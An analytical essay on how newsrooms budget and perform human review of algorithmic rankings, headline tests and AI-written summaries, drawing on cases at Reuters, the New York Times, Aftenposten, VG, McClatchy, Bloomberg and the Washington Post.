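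"A fast wrong answer is worse than a slow right one," Mahesh Ramachandran, the chief technology officer of Reuters, wrote in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, though he acknowledged the temptation to build tools for speed and beat the competition. The principle is sound, but it doesn't settle how many seconds an editor can take before a right answer is worthless to a trader.

Exact timing matters less for ordinary news sites, and the pressure to publish quickly can be harder to justify. Few readers of a local news site would notice if a story appeared at 9:04 instead of 9:02. Reach, the British newspaper group, uses a tool called Guten that suggests stories and generates copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, claims on its company blog that Guten cut the time to publish breaking news from nine minutes to 90 seconds. Some of the seven and a half minutes saved was surely typing,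 but AWS doesn't say how much was checking.

People can feel this pressure even without a direct competitor. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, one participant feared falling behind because others were using AI tools. Under time pressure, participants put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some deliberately checked less because little was at stake. Others didn't notice at the time that they had stopped checking properly, so editors' own reports of how carefully they review won't always be reliable.

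### Long queues and tired editors

Reviewing can exhaust staff even when they have no rival to beat and no time limit. Sannuta Raghu of Scroll told the Reuters Institute that checking AI-assisted work so closely is causing fatigue. Scroll responded by limiting how much AI-assisted output its staff are expected to review. The Reuters Institute doesn't say what the limit is, and there is no evidence yet on whether it has helped staff catch more errors. Scroll's response is unusual because it changes the amount of work rather than just telling people to concentrate.

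Annika Ruoranen, who led work on responsible AI at the Finnish public broadcaster Yle before becoming a consultant, worried that governing AI adds work for middle managers, who already handle the daily news and the quality of stories. She said she had to ask them to take it on, and that the "middle manager level is super packed."

These are the impressions of two people who work on AI in newsrooms, and neither measured how tiredness affects the catch rate.

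Careful reviewers can also look slow. According to Gupta, when Thomson Reuters built a tool that writes synopses, junior editors got faster with it, but senior editors took longer because they examined the AI's choices and reread the original. The company changed what it offered senior editors and how it presented the AI's output. That may have been sensible, since the tool was adding work for the best staff, but the added work was the checking that most newsroom policies ask for.

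AI also makes it easy to give editors more to check. Reuters now has AI-generated bullet points on 94% of its major stories, according to Ramachandran, whereas only 33% had bullet points before the tool existed. With the same number of stories, editors have nearly three times as many summaries to check. A separate product, Super Summaries, has added more than 3,600 companies to the agency's earnings coverage. LSEG, the financial data company that sells these summaries, says in *Spotting the hidden alpha* that they appear minutes after the results. It also says that Reuters journalists and editors oversee every one, but doesn't say how many each journalist oversees.

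### How volume sets the time per item

Reviewing 200 summaries a day at two minutes each takes 6 hours 40 minutes, nearly a whole shift. At 30 seconds each, it takes 1 hour 40 minutes. A publisher that plans for the shorter figure saves five hours of an editor's time every day.

In practice, the planning often runs the other way. Somebody decides how many summaries to publish and how many hours the desk can spare, and the time per item is whatever remains:

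*seconds per item = hours available for review × 3,600 ÷ number of items*

Suppose an editor has three hours a day for review and reads 400 words a minute. Each summary has 60 words, and the article it summarizes has 500.

| Summaries per day | Time for each | How much of the article the editor can read |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 180 seconds | All of it, with 96 seconds to spare |
| 90 | 120 seconds | All of it, with 36 seconds to spare |
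| 200 | 54 seconds | 300 of the 500 words |
| 400 | 27 seconds | 120 of the 500 words |

A newsroom policy that requires the editor to compare every summary with the full article is realistic at 90 summaries a day and impossible at 200. A product manager who switches summaries on for the sports section may make the policy impossible to follow without knowing that it exists.

Daily totals don't show how busy the worst hours are. Suppose 40 of the 200 summaries arrive between eight and nine in the morning and each takes two minutes to check. One editor can check 30 of them in that hour, so ten are still waiting at nine, and the last of those won't be ready until 9:20 even if nothing else comes in. If the newsroom won't accept that delay because of competition, the queue becomes a time limit, and the editor has to cut each check to 90 seconds.

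To set a standard its editors can meet, a newsroom has to start with how long a proper check takes. Reading the summary and the article takes 84 seconds at this pace. If one summary in 20 needs a five-minute correction, the average rises by 15 seconds to 99. One editor can then review 109 summaries in three hours. Publishing 200 a day takes five and a half hours of review, and somewhat more if the editors read at a normal speed.

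## Overruling a story ranking or a headline choice

A story's position on a page is rarely right or wrong. An editor can check a summary against its article in a minute and a half, but no amount of time will settle whether an investigation into care homes belongs above a football transfer. Overriding a ranking can still make the page better or worse, so a newsroom needs some idea of when an override is likely to help.

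### How the New York Times ranks its home page

The Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page at any time. Editors traditionally placed them all by hand. By October 2024, algorithms helped fill nearly half the page, one block of stories (or *module*) at a time, as Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the paper, explained on Nieman Lab.

Suppose the care-home investigation comes out at six in the morning. It first has to enter the *pool*, the list of stories that may appear in a module. Editors either choose the pool by hand or set rules that fill it automatically. A story outside the pool can't appear in the module, however many readers would click on it.

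An algorithm then ranks the pool. The Times often uses a *contextual bandit*, a program that tries out stories, learns which ones attract clicks and shows those more often. It can also use a reader's location and reading history. So that clicks alone don't decide the ranking, the Times can combine it with a measure of editorial importance. Editors may rank the stories themselves, or the system may infer a story's importance from how long it has been prominent on the home page. The second method saves work but gives little weight to an investigation that nobody has promoted yet.

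Finally, the system applies rules the newsroom helped write. It moves down stories a reader has already read or has seen several times. Editors can also *pin* a story, which overrides the algorithm and keeps it at the top for every reader.

Yang called pinning a rather blunt tool. Her team and the editors developed two milder ones:

| Control | What it does | If the editor forgets about it |
|---|---|---|
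| Pin | Puts the story at the top for all readers | It stays there |
| Boost | Starts the story at the top, then lowers it at a speed the editors set | The algorithm takes over |
| Exposure minimum | Guarantees each story a number of appearances before the algorithm ranks it | The algorithm takes over |

A higher minimum gives unpopular stories more of a chance but can reduce clicks, so the newsroom and the developers choose the minimum together, using experiments.

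Editors also have to see a ranking before they can sensibly overrule it. At the Times, journalists couldn't tell whether their own stories were on the home page, because the system hid stories they had already read. The developers built a browser extension that shows editors each algorithmic module and all the stories eligible for it. After the main features module switched to the algorithm permanently in spring 2024, daily updates to it fell by a third and readers engaged with it more. These results come from the developers, who don't report how often editors pin a story.

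Aftenposten, a national newspaper in Norway, uses a simpler formula, which shows why editors need a way to overrule the ranking. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, describe the system. (Three of the six work for Schibsted, the paper's owner.) Editors place the top four stories by hand, and three or four others further down. Software places most of the rest, from a pool that editors control. Before the paper added personalisation, each story had three scores from 0 to 100:

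*total = 0.5 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × performance*

Popularity depends on recent clicks, and performance depends on how often people click on the story when they see it on the front page. Recency combines the publication time with a news value that journalists set. Their judgement of a story's importance therefore affects the total score only through recency, which makes up a quarter of it.

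Suppose the care-home investigation scores 10 for popularity, 30 for performance and the maximum of 100 for recency, for a total of 37.5. A transfer rumour that scores 80, 60 and 40 on the same measures totals 65. The journalists have already given the investigation the highest news value they can, so an editor who wants it above the rumour has to override the ranking, as Aftenposten's rules allow.

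### Sophi and the missing override rate

The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, launched its Sophi software in 2015 to make most of the publishing decisions on its home page and main section pages, and to help decide when readers have to pay. By 2020 Sophi ran on 99% of the paper's digital properties, according to Hermida and Simon in *AI in the Newsroom*. That figure measures how widely the paper used Sophi, not the share of decisions the software made.

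The Globe also sold Sophi to other publishers. Press coverage praised it as a support tool that let editors "override autonomous decisions", though Hermida and Simon found that much of this coverage relied on press releases and award announcements. The power to override matters only if editors use it. If they changed one placement in ten, they were treating Sophi's page as a draft, but at one in 10,000 they were leaving the page almost entirely to the software.

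Hermida and Simon couldn't establish which was closer to the truth. For several years they tried to interview the editors, journalists and technologists who had worked on Sophi at the Globe, but were refused. They turned to BuiltWith, a service that detects the software behind public websites. It found Sophi on 49 news sites in March 2022 and 55 in April 2024, mostly local and regional sites owned by large media groups. The number of groups fell from 12 to seven over the same period.

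They suggest that local publishers may accept less control over their pages because they need the savings more and risk less damage to their reputation. This is plausible, but the adoption figures aren't enough to confirm it. Local newsrooms also tend to have few editors, so editors at the sites that adopted Sophi may have had the least time to overrule it.

None of these accounts of the Times, Aftenposten or Sophi gives an override rate. Even if they did, a newsroom would need to know whether the overrides improved the page.

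### When German editors beat an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a field experiment that compared editors' choices with an algorithm's at a German news site. The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018. The site was free, funded by advertising, and had more than 20 million visitors a month.

Each time a reader opened the home page, the system randomly chose one of two versions. In one, an editor had ordered all the stories, and every reader saw the same order. In the other, the top three stories stayed the same, but an algorithm chose the fourth for that particular reader. It picked from the roughly 80 stories already on the home page, using the reader's past clicks and what other people were reading. Typically it moved a story up ten places. The researchers then compared clicks on the fourth position:

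| Situation | Clicks on the algorithm's choice, compared with the editor's |
|---|---|
| All visits, simple comparison | 1.1% lower |
| Visits by the same reader compared with each other | About 4% higher |
| Readers with about 50 earlier visits | 18.5% higher |
| Readers with three earlier visits or fewer | Lower |
| Six days when a bug kept the algorithm from loading new personal data | 11% lower |

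The first two results differ partly because a comparison of each reader's own visits can't use data from people who came only once, and the algorithm did badly with newcomers. The 4% advantage therefore describes returning readers better than it describes the whole audience.

Editors also did better on days with surprising news. The researchers looked at days when the negotiations to form a German government in early 2018 took unexpected turns, and days when interest in sport suddenly rose, such as when Germans won gold medals at the Winter Olympics. On those days, the algorithm's version got fewer clicks on political or sports stories in the fourth position. An editor who follows politics can tell that a party's decision matters before readers have clicked on anything.

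*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), the published version of the study, estimates that the best combination of editor and algorithm would raise clicks by up to 13%. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the study, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), reports that more experienced editors did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones.

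The algorithm's task was easier in one respect because editors had already chosen which 80 stories belonged on the home page. The fourth position also gets only about 3% of the site's clicks. Claussen and colleagues estimated that automating the whole page would earn the site an extra $18,270 a month, against about $7,200 for a data scientist, but they assumed that the gain in one position would hold everywhere. By the same calculation, automating only the fourth position would earn about $550 extra a month, leaving aside any effect on clicks elsewhere.

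### What makes an override worthwhile

These results suggest that overrides help when the editor knows something that is missing from the software's data. The software has little data on new readers, and its older data can be a poor guide when the news changes unexpectedly. But an editor who moves a story up because it seems popular this morning adds no new information, since the software has already counted the clicks.

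The editor doesn't have to be certain. Suppose the software expects 30 of every 1,000 readers to click on story A and 20 to click on story B. A reporter has just told the editor that the minister in story B may resign within the hour. If that happens, 60 in 1,000 will click on B. Putting B on top is the better bet if

*chance of resignation × 60 + (1 − chance of resignation) × 20 > 30*

This is true whenever the chance is above 25%. At 10%, B would get 24 clicks per 1,000 on average, and the editor would do better to wait.

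The experiment did not test whether editors can recognise these occasions, because its editors ordered the page without seeing the algorithm's choice and so were not overruling it. An editor who can overrule any ranking may do so on the wrong days, and research on hiring suggests that this is a real danger. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more ended up with worse hires on average.

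Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled a hiring test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they knew more. A manager who has met an applicant surely feels they know more than the test score shows. Some individual overrides may still have been good, since the study compared averages. An editor's sense that a story "feels big" could come from 20 years' experience or just from a personal interest in the subject, and the editor may not be able to tell which.

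A newsroom can find out by experiment. When an editor moves a story, the system can show the new order to most readers and keep the algorithm's order for a small random group:

*gain from an override = clicks per 1,000 readers with the editor's order − clicks per 1,000 readers with the algorithm's order*

Comparing average readership with a control group over a few hundred overrides would show whether the desk's changes attract readers. The newsroom should exclude emergencies so that nobody misses a flood warning because they were in the control group.

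A front page also has purposes other than attracting clicks. An editor may want the care-home investigation at the top even though the software correctly predicts that fewer people will click on it. If it gets 20 clicks per 1,000 readers and the transfer rumour would get 30, leading with the investigation loses 500 clicks for every 50,000 readers. That override fails the test on clicks but may still be a good decision, because the editor is pursuing something the software doesn't measure. Knowing how many clicks it would lose at least helps the newsroom decide whether to accept the loss.

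Variety in what people read is another aim that clicks don't measure, and the evidence on how algorithms affect it is mixed. In the German experiment, readers who saw the algorithm's choices read about a narrower range of subjects. But in late 2023, Aftenposten tested a ranking on about 58,000 subscribers, with a personal score making up 20% of the total score. Holzleitner and colleagues report that readers opened a wider range of articles and concentrated less on the most popular ones.

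In the German test, the algorithm replaced an editor's choice and selected for each reader's favourite subject, while in Aftenposten's test, a personal score reduced the influence of a ranking based heavily on popularity. An editor who overrules a ranking to add variety therefore needs to know what that ranking prioritises.

Aftenposten's test also shows why the *click-through rate*, the share of displayed stories that people click on, can be a misleading measure of success. The rate rose with personalisation, mostly because readers saw about 12% fewer stories. The number of clicks rose by only about 1%. The researchers take this as a sign that people found what they wanted with less scrolling. They may be right, but readers also saw fewer of the headlines that an editor might have wanted them to notice.

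### Facebook's Trending Topics

Facebook once employed people to review an algorithm's suggestions, and it published a rough figure for how often they overruled it. Its Trending Topics feature, launched in January 2014, listed subjects that users were suddenly posting about. Software detected unusual increases in posts and put the subjects in a queue. From July 2014, a team hired through the consulting company Accenture reviewed them and wrote a short description of each one they accepted.

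In a letter to the chairman of a US Senate committee, Facebook (2016) stated that reviewers needed to reject as many as half of the topics in the queue. Its guidelines told them to accept any topic that represented a unique real-world event and gave them a limited set of reasons for putting one aside:

| Reason | Example or rule |
|---|---|
| No unique event | #lunch, which rises every day around noon |
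| Junk hashtag | #candy on Halloween |
| Duplicate | "Argentina/Paraguay", when #CopaAmerica was a better name for the same event |
| Too little information | All the stories are in a foreign language |
| Stale | The event is over two days old, with no significant developments |
| Hoax | The topic comes from an unreliable or satirical source |

About two-thirds of the topics that reviewers put aside were not real events. These overrides fit the rule well, because the software could count posts about a subject such as lunch but couldn't assess whether it was news. A rejection rate of one half therefore mostly reflects how crude the software was. Many of the rejections were also temporary. A topic could return to the queue after three to 24 hours, and reviewers routinely accepted it later if better sources had appeared.

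Reviewers could also make a topic more prominent if it led the coverage at five of ten named news outlets, and more prominent still if it led at all ten. They could add topics by hand, but only ones that already appeared in their review tools, according to a leaked manual described in The Next Web's *Leaked Facebook manual shows editors have near-total control over trending topics* (2016).

In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo quoted anonymous former contractors who claimed that reviewers for Facebook's Trending Topics sometimes passed over conservative topics in favour of liberal ones (MPR News, *Amid allegations of bias, Facebook explains how 'Trending Topics' works*, 2016). Facebook investigated and told the Senate that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates. It found no systematic bias but could not rule out isolated cases.

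Equal approval rates are weak evidence of fairness, for the same reason that an acceptance rate is weak evidence of careful review. Suppose the queue held 100 conservative topics, 60 of them real news, and 100 liberal topics, 50 of them real news. If reviewers approved 50 from each group, the rates would be identical, but at least ten real conservative stories would be left out. Facebook had better evidence from comparing more than 600 decisions on the topics named in the allegations with news reports from the same days, although it was investigating itself.

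That August, Facebook dismissed the contractors and made Trending more automated. According to Facebook's *Search FYI*, users now saw only a topic's name and the number of people discussing it, and software chose the accompanying article and excerpt. Staff still checked that each topic matched a current event, but nobody had to write a description any more, which was the part of the job that had required finding out what the story was.

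Under the remaining check, staff could therefore approve a topic without judging the article that software attached to it. The Next Web's *Facebook has killed the hated Trending Topics bar* (2018) reported that during its four years, Trending surfaced a story from the Daily Star, a British tabloid, claiming that the 9/11 attacks were faked. Checking that a topic was a real event wouldn't reliably stop a story like that, because an anniversary of the attacks is a real event.

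In January 2017 Facebook announced further changes that it hoped would keep out hoaxes. *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (Facebook, 2017) describes a system in which software still selected the topics and a team still reviewed them. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman, who ran Facebook's news products, explained in *Removing Trending From Facebook* (2018) that the feature was available in only five countries, brought news publishers less than 1.5% of their clicks from Facebook on average and had become less and less useful to people. Hardiman also pointed to the move towards mobile phones and video, so the loss of the curators may have had little to do with the closure.

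### When editors reject the winning headline

Headline tests give editors a different kind of algorithmic suggestion, based on what readers have just clicked. The system shows each group of readers a different headline for the same story, usually on the home page, and measures which one gets the most clicks. For *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) interviewed ten people about the practice in 2018. Nine worked for publishers, mostly in jobs such as audience development, and one worked for a company that sold testing tools.

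In two of the newsrooms, the system automatically showed the winning headline to all readers. Elsewhere, editors often made the final decision, but they had good reason to follow the test result because they wanted more people to read their stories. Interviewees also used test results to settle arguments with editors about what readers preferred.

Editors could still refuse a headline they considered inaccurate or that missed the point of the story. All sides accepted this veto, though one interviewee thought editors were too cautious and had come to confuse being dull with being ethical. Editors also rejected winning headlines because of their style. In one newsroom, they sometimes kept a vaguer, magazine-like headline on the article page and used a more explicit one on social media.

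Rejecting a headline because it is inaccurate is probably the clearest case of a worthwhile override. "Council votes to close pool" may well beat "Council votes to consult on closing pool" in a headline test, partly because it is false. The test measures only which headline people click on, but the editor knows what the council decided. An editor who rejects an accurate winner because it sounds less lively has a much weaker case, because readers' clicks are direct evidence of what appeals to them.

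To protect readers, editors have to veto a headline before it is tested. If a system divides readers equally among five headlines, a false one reaches a fifth of them before the test produces a result to overrule. In one of the automatic newsrooms, the person who set up the test was notified of the result, but nobody had to approve the winner. Hagar and Diakopoulos found that this opened testing to more of the staff but made it harder to enforce rules about quality. One interviewee said some reporters deliberately wrote clickbait because winning a test got their stories more exposure on the site.

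All of this comes from people who ran or promoted headline testing. The researchers did not interview reporters or writers, who might have described the veto differently.

Small newsrooms may never get a result worth following. If 3% of readers click on one headline and 3.6% on another, a test needs about 14,000 readers for each headline to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A home page with 2,000 visitors an hour would take 14 hours to get enough readers for both headlines, and by then the story may be old. Some of the smaller sites in the study had stopped testing because they couldn't get meaningful results. Overruling a "winner" after 500 clicks on a busy site may be poor judgement, but 15 clicks on a quiet site are too little evidence to call a headline the winner.

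AI tools can now easily produce the competing headlines. In 2018 writers or editors usually wrote them, and people in one of the automatic newsrooms took this as assurance that somebody had exercised editorial judgement. If software writes all five, that assurance is gone, so an editor has to check each headline against the article before the test begins.

There is still little evidence of how often editors overrule AI-suggested headlines. VG's one-in-six rejection rate doesn't measure this, because a second model made the rejections. Logs from a tool like the one at Reuters would need careful reading, because an editor who picks one of three headlines has turned down two without necessarily finding anything wrong with them. It would be more useful to count how often editors reject all three, or change a fact in the one they choose.

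## Checking AI-written text before publication

Editors can check an AI-written summary for accuracy, unlike a story's position on a page. How long this takes depends largely on what the editor already knows.

Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations (VG, the regional daily Bergens Tidende, and Fjell-Ljom, a small paper in Røros) how much time their human checks take, and whether that had changed as the tools improved. None of them had measured it, so the answers are staff estimates. Trattner also has ties to all three. Schibsted Media, which owns VG and Bergens Tidende, helps fund Trattner's research centre, as does Bergens Tidende itself, and Trattner is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom. The estimates are still useful because newsrooms rarely say how many minutes a check takes.

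### VG's two checks

In September 2023 VG ran an AI-written summary falsely reporting that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. Haaland had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word, as Trattner (2026) recounted in *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*. The sports editor apologised. Newsrooms kept publishing summaries but added human review, and at the papers Trattner works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication.

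Anyone who opened the Haaland article would have caught that mistake, and the claim was startling enough to make most editors open it. A plausible error wouldn't startle them into checking.

A second model checks suggested headlines and other details before the journalist does. In October it rejected one in six, but that rate doesn't show how often the first model was wrong. Suppose the first model makes 600 suggestions, 120 of them flawed, and the second model rejects 100. If 90 of those rejections are correct, journalists receive 500 suggestions, of which 30 (6%) are flawed. If only 60 are correct, 60 of the 500 (12%) are flawed. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires counting the flaws that remain.

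VG also has a tool called Buddy Reader, which explains difficult words in a story, among other things. VG said in an account on OpenAI's training site that a person reviews all of the tool's suggestions before use.

### Bergens Tidende's estimates

Reporters at Bergens Tidende publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper doesn't currently let AI write them, but AI does write a short version of each finished story. The reporter is responsible for checking that version, and then an editor checks it too. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimated how long each step takes:

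| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it afterwards | 1 to 2 minutes |

If an editor would also read a short version that the reporter had written by hand, using AI changes only the reporter's time. At the middle of each range, the paper then saves about three minutes a story, or 45 minutes to an hour a day. If the editor's check is needed only because of the AI, the saving falls to half an hour a day at most.

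The reporter's range starts at "a few seconds", but even a fast reader needs nine seconds to read a 60-word summary. A reporter who spends only a few seconds on one that long has probably glanced at it without checking it fully.

Jan Stian Vold guessed that about one in ten short versions needs a fix, or roughly two a day. The usual problem is clumsy grammar, or a summary that leaves out what the reporter considers the most important point. He wrote that there are "almost never hallucinations" (facts or quotations the model has made up) in the summaries, and that, as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. His account would not include any error that the reporter and editor both missed and no reader reported.

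Johanna Johansson, who works in Schibsted's central AI unit, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common." Trattner thinks both people can be right. Johansson was describing AI-generated content in general, while the other person was describing summaries of text the reporter had just finished. A narrow task may produce fewer errors, and a checker who knows the material may find the remaining ones faster. Trattner couldn't separate the two explanations, and Bergens Tidende's checkers may also miss some errors.

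Fjell-Ljom's experience suggests that the task matters a lot. Since January 2026 the newspaper has tried AI on more than a hundred stories, including summaries of other people's documents, rewritten press releases and first drafts. Its editor-in-chief, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, and its development editor report in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026) that the models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, dropped important context and drew firmer conclusions than the sources allowed.

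When the newspaper asked a model to summarize the minutes of a meeting, several of the summaries included quotations, although the minutes contained none. Nobody had said the words, but their content wasn't exactly wrong, so a reporter who checked only the facts would have found nothing to correct. Having the model check the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem, but the newspaper has not yet built tests it can rerun whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

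### What the reporter knows and what the reporter overlooks

Trattner argues that checking takes little effort for the person who did the original work and a lot for anyone else. Two surveys of office workers fit this argument. In a survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved. In another, of 1,150 American employees, each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. The person who receives such work often has to find out what a right answer would look like before correcting anything, while a reporter at Bergens Tidende already knows. Both surveys rely on self-reports and cover longer documents, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from who does the checking.

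The argument is convincing about how little time the check takes. A reporter who sat through the council meeting knows at once that the vote was to consult on closing the pool, and only has to read the summary. But reporters can still miss a flaw in text based on their own work, as a case at the Sacramento Bee in California shows.

McClatchy, which owns the Bee and about 30 other American papers, introduced a "content scaling agent" in March 2026. Editors use it to turn reporters' stories into summaries, roundups and versions for particular audiences. In April the Bee published one of these versions, about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him, according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review. The reporters on the original story had reviewed the new version, as company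 policy requires, but missed the mistake. The paper later removed the line without printing a correction.

Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, gave a milder account. He said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from.

The reporters were reviewing a new article made from their own reporting. To check it properly, they would have had to trace each statement about an accuser to a particular woman in the original story or their notes. Neither account includes the reporters' own explanation of why they missed the sentence. CJR suggests that the tool had given them the extra work of checking machine-written copy for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

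Familiarity may also have contributed, especially if McClatchy's version is right. A reporter who knows which of four women made a statement can understand an ambiguous sentence correctly when a reader can't. Reporters are therefore well placed to notice a false fact in a summary of their own story, but they can easily miss a sentence that will mislead someone who has only the summary. One case can't establish how often this happens, but the second check at Bergens Tidende seems worth the minute or two it takes, because the editor reads more like the public does.

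The Bee's reporters also had little reason to want the job. The newsroom learned about the tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of that reporter's own piece, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*. More than 30 union members at the paper then told management they would withhold their names from the tool's output, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* reported that at a staff meeting in March, another executive had described the tool's purpose as "we need more stories and we need more inventory". A reporter who objects to a product and must check it on top of other work may well check it less carefully, though nobody has shown that this happened with the April article.

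Some of the tool's output has no single author who could easily check it. The Bee's evening roundups, which combine several stories, have mixed up the days of the week. In a roundup of five stories, a reporter who wrote the one about a council meeting knows when it takes place but may not know when the other four events do.

If the reporter leaves, the publisher also loses the person who can check the text fastest. In September 2026 McClatchy laid off at least 90 unionised journalists and media workers. The Idaho Statesman lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to Mills Rodrigo. If the company keeps producing new versions of those reporters' stories, someone who never attended the meeting or spoke to the witness will have to check them. That person has to start from the published article, which is the slower check described in the surveys of office workers.

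### Quotations that nobody said

The Bee's reviewers at least had a human-written original to compare with, but a reporter who uses AI for research may have only the software's answer.

In spring 2026 the New York Times corrected a story about Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, because it quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as making a remark he had never made. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The newspaper said in its correction that the reporter, its Canada bureau chief, should have checked what the tool returned.

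The reporter saw a sentence in quotation marks that apparently matched the politician's known views. A proper check would have meant looking for the speech, interview or transcript it came from. Knowing Canadian politics well could not replace that check, and might even have made the invented sentence more convincing, because an expert can confirm that a politician holds a view without knowing whether the politician said those words. The same was true of Fjell-Ljom's invented quotations.

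Something similar happened at Ars Technica, a technology site that published a story with invented quotations attributed to a developer's blog, according to The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied*. The developer had unintentionally blocked ChatGPT from the blog, so the model probably made up the quotations from the web address and its instructions. An editor at the site used ChatGPT's answer without opening the blog. Checking the blog would have taken a minute and shown that the quotations weren't there.

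An editor who reads the draft later has even less evidence to judge by. Once the reporter pastes in an invented quotation, it looks like any other, with nothing to show that it came from software. In its correction, The New York Times rightly put the duty to check on the reporter, who was the last person certain to know where the quotation had come from.

### Bloomberg's corrected summaries

Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Siegler's *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*.

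One Bloomberg article correctly reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. To catch the error, a checker had to notice that the article covered two measures and match each date to the right one. That takes only a minute with the article open, but a checker who relied on remembering that "tariffs" were coming soon could easily have missed it. Bloomberg was also breaking the story, so it had reason to publish quickly. Another summary wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans (The Washington Times, 2025).

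It isn't clear whether anybody read these summaries before they appeared. Bloomberg said journalists have "full control over whether a summary appears", before and after publication, and can remove any that fall short. That lets journalists stop a summary but doesn't require them to read it.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025 the Washington Post released a podcast that turns its articles into an audio briefing based on what each user has read, even though testers had already found errors in the scripts. Before the release, the testers marked sample scripts as publishable or not, and between 68% and 84% failed across three rounds, according to Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*.

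The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so the true share of bad scripts was probably lower. But even if half of the failures were precautionary, between 34% and 42% of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended going ahead with a label warning that the podcast could contain errors.

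Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that less than 48 hours after the podcasts' release, staff had found invented and misattributed quotations and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. The newspaper's head of standards called the errors frustrating. A spokesperson defended the release as a normal stage in developing a beta product.

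The process that produced these errors had no step for an editor to review the scripts. One model wrote each script, a second model checked it for accuracy, and an artificial voice read it out, according to the Post's head of product, quoted by Chappell (2025) in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*. VG also uses a second model, but a journalist there sees what that model lets through, whereas at the Post it went straight to listeners. A note in the app advised listeners to verify the information against the source material, but few people can do that while driving.

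It would have been difficult for people to check every episode, since each user can get a different one. If everyone who got a story heard the same script, editors could have checked that script once, before the software combined it with others. Otherwise, the only practical human check was the test before launch. That test found failures, but the product launched anyway. A newsroom that asks people to review samples therefore has to decide in advance what failure rate would delay the launch.

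### When editors don't know that AI wrote the text

In many of the best-known AI scandals in journalism, editors believed they were handling a person's work. *AI in journalism*, Tobitt's (2026) running list for Press Gazette, includes many such cases.

In August 2026, the Financial Times added a note to a Harvard professor's opinion piece because the professor had used AI to condense a longer draft before sending it in, against the paper's rules. The Mississippi Free Press published a column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match. A freelance critic for the New York Times submitted a book review containing passages that an AI tool had taken from a Guardian review, and a reader spotted the overlap.

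The editors in these cases may have edited the text carefully, but to catch the problem they would have needed to check something else, such as whether the author existed, how the author had worked or whether the sentences had appeared elsewhere. Business Insider, for example, told TheWrap that it had strengthened its verification after removing two essays by a freelancer whose identity it couldn't confirm. These cases show little about how well an editor checks an AI summary that is labelled as one, so a count of review failures should exclude them.

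The list also contains an example of text that probably nobody read. In April 2026 the site Space Daily published an article that began with the model's statement that it had all the verified sources it needed and would now write the article. A careful editor can miss an ordinary factual error, but anyone who looked at the top of the page would almost certainly have noticed this one. The site's owner, Brown Brothers Media, has since said that human editors are responsible for reviewing and approving articles before publication. The technology site Futurism, which found the article, reported that the company's sites still appeared to publish articles written entirely by AI.

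### Why lists of failures can't give a failure rate

Press Gazette describes its list as a round-up of the main cases and asks readers to write in with any it has missed. Publishers can use the list to learn what kinds of mistake to expect, but not to work out what share of mistakes editors catch.

A list of errors includes only those that editors approved and somebody then noticed and made public. It omits the errors editors caught, because readers can't tell a corrected summary from one that was right from the start. It also omits how many items editors reviewed.

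In an invented example, one newsroom reviews 10,000 AI summaries, of which 500 are wrong, and its editors catch 490. Another reviews 200, of which ten are wrong, and its editors catch none. Both newsrooms publish ten errors, so if readers find them all, each gets ten entries on the list, although their catch rates are 98% and zero.

Bloomberg's figures are a real example of the same difficulty. The company said that it publishes thousands of articles a day and that 99% of its AI summaries meet its standards. If only 1,000 articles a day carried a summary, about ten summaries a day would fall short, and the three dozen corrections would account for less than four days of failures in a period of nearly three months. The rest may have been removed before publication, may have had faults too small to correct, or may still be online. Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show how many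 bad summaries Bloomberg's journalists caught.

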